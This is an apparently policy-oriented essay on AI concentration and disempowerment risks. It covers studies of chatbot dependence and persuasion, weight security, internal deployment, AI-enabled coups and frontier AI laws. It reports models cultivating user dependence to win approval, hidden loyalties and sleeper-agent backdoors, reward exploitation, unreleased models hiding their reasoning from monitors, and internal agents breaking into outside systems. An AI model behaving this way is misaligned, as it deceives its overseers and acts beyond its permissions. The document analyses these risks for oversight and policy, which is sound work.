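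Even a sensible remedy for lost wages can shift the problem from the economy to politics. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and sends every household a monthly payment. The payments replace the wages, but households now rely on the government for their income, and it needs them less than before. Their economic security rests almost entirely on the political system at a time when AI may be weakening their influence over it.

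Reversing the change would require money for organizing, officials willing to cooperate and people who can still do the work, and all three would have become scarcer. Professional skills, for example, may fade with disuse. This is the most speculative step in the argument, because no society has gone through such a change.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best data so far concern individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

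- Reality distortion: the user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion: the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

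Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

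The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, often saying they regretted a message Claude had drafted. These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

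Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics does not fully explain the increase. But the people who send ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about such mistakes, and emotional conversations could become a larger share of those rated.

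Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, but higher than average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not realize the beliefs were false. A lab that trained a model to maximize such ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI may have done with its flattering GPT-4o update.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, picking the answer it scored highest did not much change how often such answers appeared. Anthropic's training therefore did not seem to strongly reward disempowering answers, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

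The study covers one company's consumer product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone became more dependent over months. Claude classified the conversations, though more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a person's. Most important, the study does not test whether institutions need people less. Someone who follows bad dating advice still works, votes and pays taxes, so institutions still rely on them. Two of the study's four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they treat the individual harm as separate from the societal one.

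### Can a chatbot change political views unnoticed?

A company could also deliberately use a popular chatbot to influence its users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed quickly, but they might not notice a subtler attempt.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other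 participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Covert persuasion mostly failed because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to every participant's screen, but 40% of the targeted group still never encountered the subject. The reported effect of open persuasion is probably somewhat larger than it would be in practice, since the researchers measured it right after the conversation. In a related test about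 social media, about 40% of the effect had faded three weeks later.

AI can persuade people who agree to a discussion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. The experiment by Velez and colleagues offers a good explanation, at least for chatbots that wait for users to raise a subject. An agent that also chose which news its owner read and drafted replies to friends would have more opportunities to persuade.

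The danger of covert persuasion comes mainly from concentration. If one company could shift a million voters by 1 percentage point, it would change 10,000 votes in its chosen direction. If ten companies with equal audiences pushed in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. However, gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to manipulate voters, so the weakness of covert persuasion is only limited evidence against it.

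### How an adviser could gain control

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine AI that can only give advice. People may become dependent on such AI, even though it seems safe because they can always ignore its advice. For example, a driver who gets good directions every day may stop checking them, and after a year may be unable to find the way alone.

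The model tracks reliance, the share of a person's actions that follow the advice. Some messages, such as flattering ones, build reliance, which can also fade over time. If reliance is ε, the strength of the message is η and the rate of fading is δ, then reliance in the next round is:

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The AI adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more give more approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the worse answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points but raises reliance from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before.

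In a 15-round conversation, the first reliance-building message later gains the adviser about 0.097 points, less than the adviser loses by sending it. In a 16-round conversation, the later gain is 0.102 points, so the adviser does better by sending the message. With no limit on length, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

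A safety test at launch could miss this, since reliance starts low and each message looks harmless. Oberman finds that two other safeguards help. A firm limit on reliance restricts how much control the person can lose, and erasing the adviser's memory after short sessions removes the reward for building dependence. Neither undoes advice the person has already acted on, such as selling a house, and erasing memory also makes the adviser less useful.

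The exact switch between 15 and 16 rounds comes from invented numbers, and the model has not been fitted to real users. It also assumes that the adviser maximizes approval over the whole relationship, while the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed no strong tendency toward dependence. Still, the result is a reason to test AI advisers over months of use. A lab could shorten memory for all its users at once, though it might lose customers. With open weights, each operator would decide separately whether to shorten memory.

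### Jobs and labor's share of income

If AI were already replacing people's economic contribution, workers' share of national income should be shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. But by another common measure, labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses, it fell from more than 60% around 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. Generative AI cannot have caused most of that fall, which came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

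There are some signs of an effect on young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from millions of US workers and reported in August 2025 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies might explain part of the difference. Few executives in the four-country survey reported any effect on employment.

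These figures do not show that AI is replacing human labor across the economy, but they can't rule out that it will later, because wages could rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI takes over one task after another. At first, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and pay rises. Once few tasks remain, too many people compete for them and pay collapses. A good job market today would therefore be weak evidence about pay once AI has taken over most tasks.

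### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops that speed up the loss of human influence but none that slow it down. People have often fought disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize.

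Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government controls both AI and public debate more tightly. The "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to occur despite all these differences.

This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome. But resistance works best while employers still need the people who resist. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for almost five months, because studios could not easily replace them. A strike by workers whose jobs AI can already do would put much less pressure on employers. The machine breakers did not stop mechanization, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Slow losses may also provoke less resistance than sudden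 ones, since no single layoff or office closure seems decisive.

Differences between countries could preserve working examples of human-run institutions, but those differences could disappear if governments believe that relying on people weakens their armies or economies.

### Would people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure and slow adoption to keep people in control. Their argument best addresses the risk that AI systems will ignore their owners' instructions, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that follow them. A landlord's AI agent could raise rents as instructed, and a company's agent could cut staff as its shareholders wished. Each owner would be in control, but tenants and workers would have less influence than before.

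Slow adoption does help, because it gives governments time to respond. If a government notices after five years that tax revenue is shifting from wages to AI profits, it can still strengthen courts, protect the right to strike or limit the automation of the police. Rapid progress at the frontier shortens that time but does not eliminate it as long as most organizations change slowly.

### Would owning capital protect people?

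People who lost their wages could live on income from shares or on public payments. Income from shares would currently be very unequal, since the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of the stock that households hold. A public fund could spread ownership more widely.

Alaska has tried a version of this since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. The next governor won office in 2018 after promising larger payments, but lawmakers did not restore the full amount every year. Voters could punish the cut because they still had political power, which did not come from the dividend.

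Capital ownership is therefore a good remedy for poverty but only a partial one for lost influence. Its value depends on courts and governments continuing to respect ordinary people's property, even if those people contribute little to the economy.

### Would loyal assistants protect people?

AI assistants that served their users' interests might warn them about the long-term effects of their choices, but this may not prevent harms that arise when many people each make a choice that makes sense for them. Suppose 1,000 companies each ask a loyal assistant whether to replace half their staff. Each assistant may correctly say yes, because the company would save money and its own workers are only a tiny share of its customers. But if all 1,000 companies follow the advice, they lose many of their shared customers.

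Loyal assistants could also help people act together, for example by finding others with the same problem, drafting a law or negotiating an agreement. This is probably the most hopeful reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but acting together would work only if institutions still had to respond to what people agreed on.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of rival AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever deliberately give up some decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover"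 of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) describes Amodei as accusing his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

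The companies are closer in practice than this exchange suggests, since all three are building agents that make more decisions for their users. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to government. Deciding one housing claim is a task, but an agency that gave AI every claim would let it decide much of how the state treats its poorer citizens, even if no one had proposed that AI should govern.

There is a serious case for handing some decisions to AI agents. If a benefits agency's caseworkers wrongly rejected 300 claimants a month and an AI agent wrongly rejected ten, insisting on human decisions would wrongly deny benefits to 290 more people each month. But the agency could let the agent decide while elected officials set the rules, claimants kept a right of appeal to a person, and enough caseworkers kept their skills to take the work back. A law might have to protect those caseworkers' jobs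 from budget cuts.

### Which steps depend on broad use?

The gradual disempowerment argument applies to lab-centered development as well as broad integration. Some of its steps are stronger when AI is widespread, and others when a few labs or a state control the best systems.

| Step in the argument | Many people and firms use AI | A few labs or a state run the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | True | Equally true |
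| Competition replaces people | Strong pressure on almost every employer | Depends on whether the labs sell AI labor or enter other industries |
| Votes and laws may not hold | Many owners and users can still refuse to cooperate | Rulers need the cooperation of fewer people |
| Losses reinforce each other | Through many separate markets and habits | Through a few rich and well-connected organizations |
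| The change is hard to reverse | Nobody can stop it alone | A few people could stop it but may not want to |

Replacement under competition depends most on broad use. If labs kept their strongest models for their own research, most accountants and caseworkers would keep their jobs for longer. But a lab could still replace people without sharing its models. It could open its own accounting firm, run by a small staff and thousands of agents, and take customers from firms that still employed people.

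The cultural steps also depend heavily on broad use, since AI cannot replace friends, writers or teachers unless many people turn to it. However, a few companies now train the models behind most conversations with AI, so their training choices largely determine what it spreads among its billion users.

The oil comparison fits lab-centered development better. A government can live on oil partly because the money comes from a small number of wells it can tax and guard. A few labs and data centers would provide similar income. If AI profits came from a million businesses instead, the government would need far more owners to cooperate, much as it needs taxpayers now. A state could likewise need fewer people to cooperate in using force, because one reliable AI system could replace many soldiers who might have refused an order, whether or not ordinary citizens had good AI of their own. A small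 group could also use such a system to seize power suddenly, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment.

Today's arrangement combines the weaknesses of broad integration and lab-centered development. Employers throughout the economy can buy AI labor and feel pressure to do so, while much of the income from selling it goes to a few labs. Open weights would spread that income and make it harder for one company to steer everyone, but they would also make AI labor cheaper, which would increase the pressure to replace people. Restricting access would reduce that pressure but give the labs more power. Neither change alone would preserve the ability of workers, voters and officials to refuse.

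## What does society gain and lose when a few labs hold the strongest models?

Keeping the strongest models in a few labs gives those labs more power but also makes the models easier to guard, inspect and switch off. How much everyone else benefits depends on what people outside the labs can see and what they can make the labs do.

### Fewer places to guard and inspect

Suppose each lab with a frontier model has a 2% chance each year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is then about 18% with ten such labs and about 6% with three. A single theft could undo every other lab's precautions, because nobody can recall the stolen copies.

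Inspection is also easier with fewer sites. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A government could afford to do the same at five labs, but not at thousands of organizations that run their own copies of an open-weight model.

A pause would also be easier to arrange among a few labs. If each pair of labs needed its own agreement before slowing down, three labs would need three agreements and ten would need 45. One lab can delay training alone, as Anthropic did in November, but its competitors can use the time to catch up. Having few labs makes inspections and a joint pause practical, but someone still has to send the inspectors and negotiate the agreements.

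### Attackers with cheap models

Criminals are already using widely available AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type of attack. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

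This evidence only partly supports keeping AI under the control of a few labs. The resold access shows that criminals can also use models whose weights never leave the provider's servers. The provider can at least look for suspicious accounts and close them, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. But if ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, helping small organizations install security updates might protect more people than restricting models would.

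Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model safer before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. A model good at programming probably learns much of what it needs for hacking anyway. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

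### Do defenders need the same tools?

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it, so Moonshot's change probably also made its model slightly worse at helping a hospital test its own network. If a law kept strong models from the public, the hospital would have weaker tools, while a hostile intelligence service could still build or steal better ones.

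Labs can reduce this problem by giving defenders early access, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the chosen defenders have about that long to fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. A large software company can use this time well because one fix protects every customer who installs it, but many customers won't install it, as the Log4j flaw showed. A small hospital is also unlikely to be on a lab's list of trusted defenders.

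The argument for equal access is much weaker for biological weapons. A company can send out a software fix in a day, but a vaccine usually takes months or years to develop, test and deliver. Giving everyone expert help with dangerous viruses would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders. A lab that hosts its model can refuse to help with such viruses while still helping customers find flaws in their own software. It can't enforce that distinction once the weights are public.

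### What labs do with models before release

The public sees only some of what labs build. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect labs to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and think labs may never release some of them.

They give two main reasons. A model that can do an AI researcher's job may be worth more to a lab for building the next model than as a product. Selling access would also help competitors speed up their own research. A lab that believes the first company to reach AGI will win most of the market has a strong reason to keep its best model to itself.

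Labs sometimes waited months to release models even before AI could do much of their research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. OpenAI had good reasons for caution, since criminals could use copied voices for fraud, and it used the time for safety research.

Internal models may also have fewer safeguards, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach. Labs use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, to study dangerous abilities and test their defenses. Internal models can have more access too. According to Kwon and Casper, a lab may let these models read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which an ordinary customer's chatbot can do.

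Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own aims while helping to build its successors. It might pass those aims on to them, or weaken the software that monitors it. They had no public evidence of what permissions labs gave their models, so this part of their argument is about what could happen. They recommend that labs test for such deception before using a model internally, limit which employees can use it, and tell selected government agencies what it can do.

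### How little outsiders can see

When a public model misbehaves, users complain, researchers test it and competitors criticize it. An internal model produces none of these signals, so Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators know little beyond what the company tells them. Internal models can also change without a clear release date. A lab might test a model in January, then train it further on company data and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could have very different abilities, even if no single change seemed large enough to require another test.

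*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2025) estimates that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a lab's best internal model could handle tasks roughly two to six times as long as the public knows is possible.

Kokotajlo expects this secrecy to leave very few people in charge of decisions that affect everyone. A few dozen employees would judge whether the system was trustworthy, and company leaders and a few White House officials would decide which of the employees' warnings to act on. For example, the leaders and officials might have to decide whether to spend months rebuilding the system into a weaker one whose reasoning people could monitor. Under competitive pressure, they might convince themselves that the existing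 system was probably safe.

He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work on the first atomic bombs secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies. Secrecy around AI could likewise exclude the people who would correct a mistake while failing to stop a determined rival from learning the secrets.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing breakthroughs would make other developers race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants labs to keep their weights secret but publish their best internal models' test scores and their reasons for thinking those models are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab uses internally.

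Broad access to the strongest models would let far more people look for errors, but each account would also give spies or competitors another way in. Limiting access to a few hundred carefully chosen researchers would reduce that risk. However, if the lab chose them, it could leave out its toughest critics, so an independent body should choose them instead.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

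Secrecy could also hide what people do with AI. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. The people most likely to attempt this are the leaders of AI labs, heads of state and military officials. The argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

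A coup now needs many people's cooperation. As a summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or warn others. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways that AI could remove this obstacle:

- Open loyalty: leaders replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- Hidden loyalty: an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly serves someone else.
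- Exclusive access: a few people control abilities, such as advanced hacking, that nobody else can match.

A hidden loyalty could spread from a lab into a government. Suppose a lab's chief executive uses a private model without safeguards to train the next public model. The public model behaves normally except in a political crisis, when it favors the executive. It then helps train its successors, which keep the same loyalty. Over several years, ministries and the armed forces come to use these models for planning, communications and drone control, and officials believe they control the systems until a crisis comes.

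Ordinary safety training might not remove such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Recognizing a date is much simpler than plotting to take over a country, but the experiment shows that a model can keep a harmful behavior that rarely appears in normal use.

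Slow military adoption of AI would make a coup harder. AI can't replace soldiers who might refuse an order until an army has bought the machines and learned to trust them, which could take decades. But a plot that relied on hacking or strategic advice would need much less help from the army. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it easy for a system with its own aims to take power, because they couldn't easily use people to control it.

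Wider access would make exclusive abilities less likely but would not prevent hidden loyalties. A loyalty planted in a model with a billion users could reach far more organizations than one in a model that never left the lab. Governments could reduce the danger by using models from several developers for important work and by keeping records of who trained each model and what instructions they gave it. The records would need to be outside the control of anyone who could plant a loyalty.

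### One Western project or several?

Some people want to combine the leading Western labs into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares this with keeping several labs. Both options are lab-centered, so the comparison is about how much concentration of control is too much.

A merger would remove the pressure on Western companies to release a model before a competitor does. This benefit might be small if regulation could limit that pressure without a merger. But competition also gives companies reasons to expose one another's faults and publish safety research.

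The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling American chips extended the United States' lead from six months to 12, the country could later use several months of that lead to work on safety. But China might respond by merging its own labs and trying harder to steal American model weights. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and if the government had justified it as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult.

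Hadshar and Davidson see a clearer danger in the power a single project would hold. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to others. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president can give more attention to one project than to five. Rules could require it to share access and could limit its political influence, but a powerful project might later persuade the government to weaken them.

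A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each, but it would also be a much more valuable target and might attract far more serious attacks than any of the three labs in the earlier example. Those labs together had about a 6% yearly chance of a theft, so a single project would be more secure only if its own chance stayed below 6%. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate labs.

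Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and think how well either option is run matters more than the number of projects.

They also explain how they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, or regulation would fail to limit racing between several projects. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for more time to make AI safe.

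*Pacing the Frontier* has since strengthened the racing objection by warning about competitive pressure. But the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without merging any companies, so it may be able to enforce safety rules on several labs too.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with many companies that adapt and sell them. Or several labs could continue separately but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. This second option would leave several organizations with the expertise to question the body's decisions. The body's members would need protection from both the labs and the government of the day.

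### Employees' fears about unreleased models

By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The article's more than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

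An Anthropic mathematician used one of the same unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the control problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

Anonymous accounts can't show how many employees share these fears, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these employees can see evidence that outsiders can't, and public records already support part of their account. Internal models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach.

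One proposal was to keep frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right that withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but does nothing to stop the lab's own agents from attacking other systems. Mills describes a possible arrangement in which labs keep their strongest models and give outsiders some of the benefits through specialized products for business, science and mathematics. Hospitals and universities might then receive useful discoveries without being able to test the model that produced them. If labs choose this arrangement, outside inspection will matter more, because customers will no longer be using the strongest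 models and noticing their faults.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can alert outsiders to danger only if they feel free to speak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

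The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

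Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reasons to protect security details, and someone doing honest safety work could still break its rules. Outsiders can't judge because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled.

Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. The researchers said they feared the company's statements had already done so. Employees who do not know exactly which conversation broke the rules may tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules for talking to evaluators and asking someone independent to review the three cases.

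The law gives researchers in this position limited protection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR.

### What can outside evaluators examine?

Outside evaluators still depend largely on the labs' permission. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Labs can also limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. The researchers OpenAI fired urged it in their letter to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company.

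The kind of access evaluators have matters as much as how many of them there are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, failed.

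Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, and a real model's hidden aim could be much harder to find. Still, the result suggests that Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 researchers with ordinary access would work better alongside a small group of inspectors with deeper access. Those inspectors could work on the lab's own computers, so the weights would stay inside the lab.

### Four laws and their limits

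Four laws now give outsiders some power over the largest developers. The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All four laws apply to at least some internal use, but they differ in who checks what a lab reports.

| Law | Does it reach models used only inside a lab? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
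|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, through confidential risk summaries | The state's emergency office receives reports, with no independent audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, through similar summaries | An office of the state's financial regulator, with no independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
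| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Yes, through similar summaries | State officials, plus an independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| European Union's AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Probably, though lawyers dispute the research exemption | The European Commission, which can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

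In California, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

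California lawmakers weakened their original rules by removing assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Confidentiality can protect security details, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking a lab's conclusions.

New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives regulators somewhat more control. A large developer must register with the state before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and the state must approve any change to the three-month reporting schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. However, lawmakers dropped earlier provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law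 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Both laws require a developer to review its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines the word. A lab with 50 researchers using a model every day could claim it was still testing. Regulators also receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, so they have little way to notice if a lab has left out a worrying result.

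Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, and it sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could compare a lab's summaries with its records, which neither of the other states requires. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance with the law, so a lab that followed its own safety plan could pass even if the plan was too weak to prevent a disaster.

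State fines are also small for the largest developers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine would cost it $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. State penalties might still matter if a court found that a company had lied about safety, because customers and investors would learn of it.

#### Would the state laws have caught the 2026 incidents?

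The deadlines in California and New York apply only to what the laws call critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The Medicare breach probably meets none of these conditions. The agent entered a government website without permission, but there is no sign that it injured anyone, caused $1 billion in damage or deceived OpenAI. If the same thing happened in 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably not apply. A better rule would also require labs to report promptly whenever an internal agent enters someone else's computer system without authorization, and to tell the system's owner. Most of these incidents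 would do minor harm, but reports of them could reveal a dangerous pattern before it led to a catastrophe.

#### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

Europe's law allows much larger fines, but some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests inside a lab, which would put them beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). By mid-October 2026, after agents attacked outside systems, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

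Kwon and Casper, writing before this dispute, read the law more broadly, as applying when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which can include internal deployment. One exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model made to study how deception works. They think a lab that uses AI to speed up product development should not qualify.

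A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think the exemption may stop applying once a company starts using a system for real work. OpenAI's agent was working on a task about medical spending, so the Commission could argue that the agent was already in service. OpenAI could reply that the run was part of developing the model. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests fit the exemption more easily, since they were meant to measure what the models could do.

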